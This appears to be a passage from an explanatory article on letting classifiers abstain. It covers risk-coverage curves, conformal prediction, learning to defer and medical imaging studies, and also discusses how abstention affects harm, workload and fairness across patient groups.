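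The best-supported conclusion is that the site's classification was out of date and nobody corrected it before the strike. A United Nations fact-finding mission officially concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, though this finding is non-binding. The classification error had terrible consequences, but the public evidence doesn't show that an overconfident neural network caused the error.

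### Checks that nobody had to make

Under US targeting doctrine, as The Decoder describes it, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. A separate, optional process called target vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A review by civilian-harm specialists had become routine in recent years but was also optional. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and that none of them reviewed the site.

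The speed of the campaign made any check harder. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If 99.9% of the classifications behind 1,000 targets are right, one is wrong on average. The people who make the final decision therefore need information that didn't come from the same database, and time to look for the error.

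Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but as with the cattle-pen camera, estimating how many errors it misses would require checking a random sample of the targets it passed against recent images and other sources.

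## Does letting the classifier abstain reduce the harm?

Letting a classifier abstain usually lowers the error rate among the answers it still gives, sometimes by a lot. The effect on harm is less certain, because confident mistakes still get through and someone has to deal with every case the classifier declines.

### Trading answers for accuracy

Two numbers describe a system that can abstain. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, gives the usual definitions:

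coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose the wildlife camera takes ten pictures. Ranking them by confidence shows what happens as the cut-off drops to let in one more picture at a time:

| Confidence | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Wrong (the jaguar) | 30% | 33% |
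| 0.93 | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.77 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.64 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns gives the risk-coverage curve. With no abstention, three answers in ten are wrong, a risk of 30%. A cut-off of 0.7 withholds the answers for three pictures, two of them mislabelled, and lowers the risk to 14%. A stricter cut-off of 0.95 raises the risk to 33%, because the mislabelled jaguar is one of only three pictures left.

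The average of the ten risks, 0.187, summarises the curve, and lower is better. If the three mistakes had been the three least confident answers, the average would have been 0.065. The curve depends on confidence only through the order in which it ranks the pictures, so a badly calibrated network can still have a good curve.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain is to have it answer only when its softmax confidence reaches a cut-off. Chow's rule sets that cut-off from the cost of a referral. If that cost is unknown, one can instead pick a tolerable error rate and look for the cut-off that lets the classifier answer the most cases without exceeding it.

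A cut-off that looks good on a few hundred pictures may just have been lucky. Gogulapati guards against this in four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate cut-offs before looking at the labels of the calibration pictures, a set kept aside for this purpose.
2. For each cut-off, count the calibration pictures it accepts and the mistakes among them.
3. Use these counts to compute a cautious upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for the number of candidates.
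4. Among the cut-offs whose limit is within the target, choose the one that accepts the most pictures.

The allowance in the third step increases the number of accepted pictures needed. With a single candidate, 59 accepted pictures without a mistake are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, so each had to meet a standard 315 times stricter, which takes at least 171 accepted pictures without a mistake.

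An 18-layer ResNet misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. With a cut-off on the entropy of its softmax output, set using 1,000 calibration pictures and a 5% target, the network answered 84.8% of the test pictures and got 2.05% of those wrong. It therefore withheld about 534 of the 708 mistakes, along with about 984 correct answers. The guarantee holds only if later pictures come from the same population as the calibration pictures, so it doesn't cover a picture of an animal outside that population, such as a jaguar.

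### Does a second signal help?

Softmax confidence depends only on the network's output, so researchers keep looking for other information. Gogulapati measured how far a picture's features were from the centre of its predicted class. Using this distance to detect mistakes gave an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the top softmax probability. Combining distance with softmax probability and entropy gave 0.881, worse than softmax probability alone.

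The combined score came from a small model that Gogulapati fitted on 1,000 pictures, only 76 of them mislabelled, and trained to estimate error probabilities accurately rather than to rank the pictures well. This may be why adding information made the score worse. The experiment used one network, a deliberately simple distance and ordinary test pictures, so it provides little evidence about unlisted animals, which are the main reason for using distance scores.

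Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested another popular idea, that a trustworthy label should survive small changes to the picture. They applied six mild changes, including rotation, blur and added noise, and scored how much the label and the confidence changed. On clean pictures, this score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting mistakes in every family of networks. For one group of convolutional networks its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

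They also proved a result that helps explain why. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest logits. A change to the picture can flip the label only if

margin ≤ √2 × size of the resulting shift in the logits

With a margin of 3, for example, the shift must be at least 2.1. Softmax confidence already reflects the margin, so stability adds information only if wrong answers shift more than right answers with the same margin. On clean pictures they hardly did, and the size of the shift at a fixed margin predicted mistakes barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.515).

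Stability did help when something had distorted the confidence itself. Its AUROC for separating clean pictures from ones that an attacker had altered to fool the network was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. A value below 0.5 means that the altered pictures tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, though the attack then succeeds much less often. Stability also beat the margin on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, but not under other kinds of shift.

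For ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures, then, a plain softmax cut-off remains hard to beat.

### Training the network to decline

A network can also learn when to abstain. One option is to add "abstain" classes, as Roy and colleagues did for rare skin conditions, but this requires training examples of inputs the network should decline.

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, doesn't need such examples. The network has one output that chooses the label and another, the selection head, that returns a number g between 0 and 1 for how strongly to accept the picture. Training minimises

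sum of (g × penalty) / sum of g + λ × (shortfall in coverage)²

The first part is the average penalty, weighted towards the accepted pictures. On its own, it would reward the network for accepting only the easiest picture. The second part prevents this by adding an extra penalty, scaled by the constant λ, whenever the average g falls below a chosen coverage such as 0.8. A third output labels every picture during training, so the network still learns from the hard ones.

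The selection head learns from pictures of listed classes. Nothing in this penalty teaches it to decline a jaguar whose features match a leopard's.

### Choosing who answers

A cut-off on confidence ignores how good the person on the other end is. Suppose a camera takes equal numbers of three kinds of picture, and the ranger has time for one third of them (the numbers are invented):

| Pictures | Network right | Ranger right |
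|---|---|---|
| Animals in clear daylight | 98% | 99% |
| Animals in tall grass at dusk | 60% | 55% |
| Similar spotted cats | 75% | 95% |

If the network labels every picture, 77.7% of the labels are right. If its confidence matches its accuracy, a confidence cut-off sends the dusk pictures to the ranger, and accuracy falls to 76.0%. Sending the ranger the spotted cats instead raises accuracy to 84.3%.

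Learning to defer trains a network for this second arrangement. Each training example comes with the right label and the expert's answer, and the network has an extra "defer" output. Training rewards that output on pictures the expert is likely to get right and the network is likely to get wrong. The drawback is that someone has to collect many answers from the expert first, and a new expert with different strengths would require a new set.

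CoDoC, a 2023 system from Google researchers and their partners, applied this idea to medical AI that was already trained. It needs only the AI's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. It uses these to learn the score ranges in which clinicians are right more often than the AI, then sends new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from a UK screening programme, where two readers normally judge each case and a third settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These were simulations on old cases, so clinicians might respond differently if they knew that the AI's prediction was uncertain.

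### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction builds prediction sets, the lists of labels that Stutz, Roy and colleagues used for skin conditions. To make the sets miss the right label at most 5% of the time:

1. Take 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. Give each picture a score of 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label, so a high score means the network did badly.
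3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new picture, return every label whose score would be within the limit.

If the limit is 0.7, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.3. A picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, while a picture with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both. When only two labels exist, giving both amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee follows from a short argument, which Kalita and Singh also use for a related result. The set misses the right label only if the new picture's score is above the limit, which puts it among the five highest of the 100 scores. If the pictures are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely, the new picture's score is equally likely to have any rank. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5%. The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor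 network produces larger and less useful sets.

Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right label "coverage". They also use that word for the share of cases answered, so "inclusion rate" is clearer. A 95% inclusion rate doesn't mean that 95% of the definite answers, the sets with only one label, are right. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 pictures into two classes, giving both labels to 400 pictures and one label to the other 600. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all 50 misses fall among the 600, and 8.3% of the definite answers are wrong.

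### Lung-cancer slides

In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction in TRUECAM, a system that classifies scanned tissue slides as one of two common lung cancers. The figures below come from the preprint. A journal version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, according to Vanderbilt Health, one of the institutions involved.

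TRUECAM makes two changes before applying conformal prediction. It makes the network's features preserve distances between inputs, so that unusual slides stand out. It also discards the parts of a slide that don't help tell the two cancers apart, such as inflamed tissue without tumour cells. These parts made up about two thirds of the training image tiles for the first network tested.

At a target inclusion rate of 95%, TRUECAM reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. The original network's accuracy of 84.3% implies a test set of roughly 90 patients.

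Abstention explains only about half of the improvement. The two changes to the network raised its accuracy to about 90% even when it had to answer, which leaves around nine mistakes. Abstaining then removed about five more, at the price of withholding about ten answers that would have been right. (These are estimates from rounded averages.)

With a stricter target, fewer patients get a definite answer. At an inclusion rate of 99%, with no tissue discarded, only 1.9% of definite answers were wrong, compared with about one in eight under forced choice. But the system gave a correct definite answer for only about 32 patients. That number is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a rival method, in which about six extra correct answers amounted to a 23.4% increase. The system therefore left roughly two thirds of the patients to a pathologist.

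The guarantee failed when the slides included other cancers. Zhang and colleagues added an equal number of patients with cancers of the bladder, eye, uterus or adrenal gland, and the inclusion rate fell by almost exactly half, from 0.95 to 0.478, as one would expect when half of the patients have a disease that isn't on the list.

TRUECAM therefore also screens for slides of other cancers, with an AUROC of 0.949 compared with 0.876 for the original network. But a threshold that caught 99% of the other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung-cancer patients. A less strict threshold lets more slides of other cancers through, and Zhang and colleagues compensated by enlarging the prediction sets. This kept the inclusion rate near 0.95 over a wide range of mixtures, but the system abstained more as the share of other cancers grew.

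TRUECAM was not tested with pathologists handling the cases it declined, so the results show that the system gave fewer wrong answers, but not whether patients got more accurate diagnoses.

### Four findings on one X-ray

A chest X-ray can show several problems at once, so a network may be confident about one and unsure about another. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) studied enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, fluid inside the lungs, and consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung.

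For each finding, they computed the entropy of the network's probability p:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.693, when p is 0.5. A threshold of 0.58 treats probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73 as uncertain, while a threshold of 0.69 covers only those between about 0.46 and 0.54.

In this first version, the system declined an image only if all four findings were uncertain. A confident "no" for an enlarged heart was enough to make it answer for the other three findings, even if they were uncertain. On one of the three collections, AUROC improved for an enlarged heart but fell for the other three findings, including from 0.733 to 0.680 for consolidation. This can happen if confident misses remain and make up a larger share of the remaining cases that have the condition.

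Aperstein and colleagues report that abstention raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 in their overall comparison. But the four figures listed for the entropy method average only 0.80, so the gain may be much smaller.

The 2026 version decides separately for each finding whether to abstain. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), the research group's summary of a revised manuscript, reports that balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.09 on 11,212 images when the system answered 70% of the questions. Balanced accuracy also improved on two other collections, and when one collection was left out of training.

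*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026), a news article on the published paper, reports slightly different figures, with gains of 0.07 to 0.09 and a 25–36% drop in balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate). If the largest gain goes with the largest drop, balanced error fell from about 0.25–0.28 to about 0.16–0.21. This is a real improvement, but many of the answers the system gave were still wrong.

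The saving in radiologists' time may also be smaller than 70% coverage suggests, because a radiologist who opens an image to check one finding will probably look at the others too. If the system abstains on 30% of the images for each of the four findings, and its abstentions are independent across findings, then 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the images need a radiologist to check at least one finding. That share falls to 30% if the system abstains on the same images for all four findings.

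### Confident errors still get through

Abstention based on confidence can't catch a mistake the network makes with high confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026), for example, the system got 34 of 1,000 scans wrong before abstaining. Its selection was quite good, since 12 of the 18 answers it withheld were wrong, but the other 22 mistakes still went out as normal answers. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, fell from 3.40% to 2.24%.

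A stricter cut-off would have withheld more answers, but this helps only if the classifier is less confident in its remaining mistakes than in most of its correct answers. Reasoning training can also make language models less likely to abstain.

Lev Goukassian's framework for financial decisions, *Ternary Logic (TL)*, makes abstention a formal part of the system. An action can proceed, halt or enter an "Epistemic Hold", which pauses it for more data or human review when uncertainty passes a threshold. The suggested hold rate of 15–25% is a design target rather than a test result, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested the framework independently. A formal hold state would make abstentions easier to log and enforce, but an overconfident model would still rarely trigger it.

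### Some groups gain less, or lose

An average improvement can also hide a decline for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence cut-offs on five image and text datasets where networks tend to learn a misleading shortcut.

In one task, the network had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube. The answer matters most for these patients, because some have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

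Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy fared worse:

- When the task was to label hair colour in photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy *fell* as coverage dropped.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered half of the cases, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

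Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, a signed measure of confidence that differs from the logit margin above. For a two-class network, it is zero when both labels get a probability of 0.5, positive for a confident right answer and negative for a confident wrong one. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Jones and colleagues prove that, if the margins follow one of a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining cases if accuracy started above 50% and lowers it if accuracy started below.

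Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the network answers only when its confidence is at least 0.88, a margin of 1 in either direction. The results would be:

| Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 65% | 35% | 76% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the first and last groups grows from 44 to 64 percentage points. The last group also gets fewer answers, and more than two thirds of those are wrong.

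Evening out accuracy across groups before adding abstention may help. Jones and colleagues used a training method that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires a group label for each training example, and many datasets may lack these labels.

### When declining means another journey

Every abstention takes up someone's time. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed this in clinics in Thailand, where nurses were using a Google system to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the system rejected about 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor in quality to grade.

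Many of the clinics could not darken a room properly, so their photographs were often dimmer or blurrier than the system required. If the system rejected a photograph, the patient might have to see a specialist at another hospital on another day, which could mean a long trip and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs in which they could see no sign of disease.

The system declined because of poor image quality rather than low confidence in a diagnosis, but the harm to patients is the same. That harm also depends on what happens after the system declines. The researchers later had eye specialists review the rejected photographs and the patient's records first, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip.
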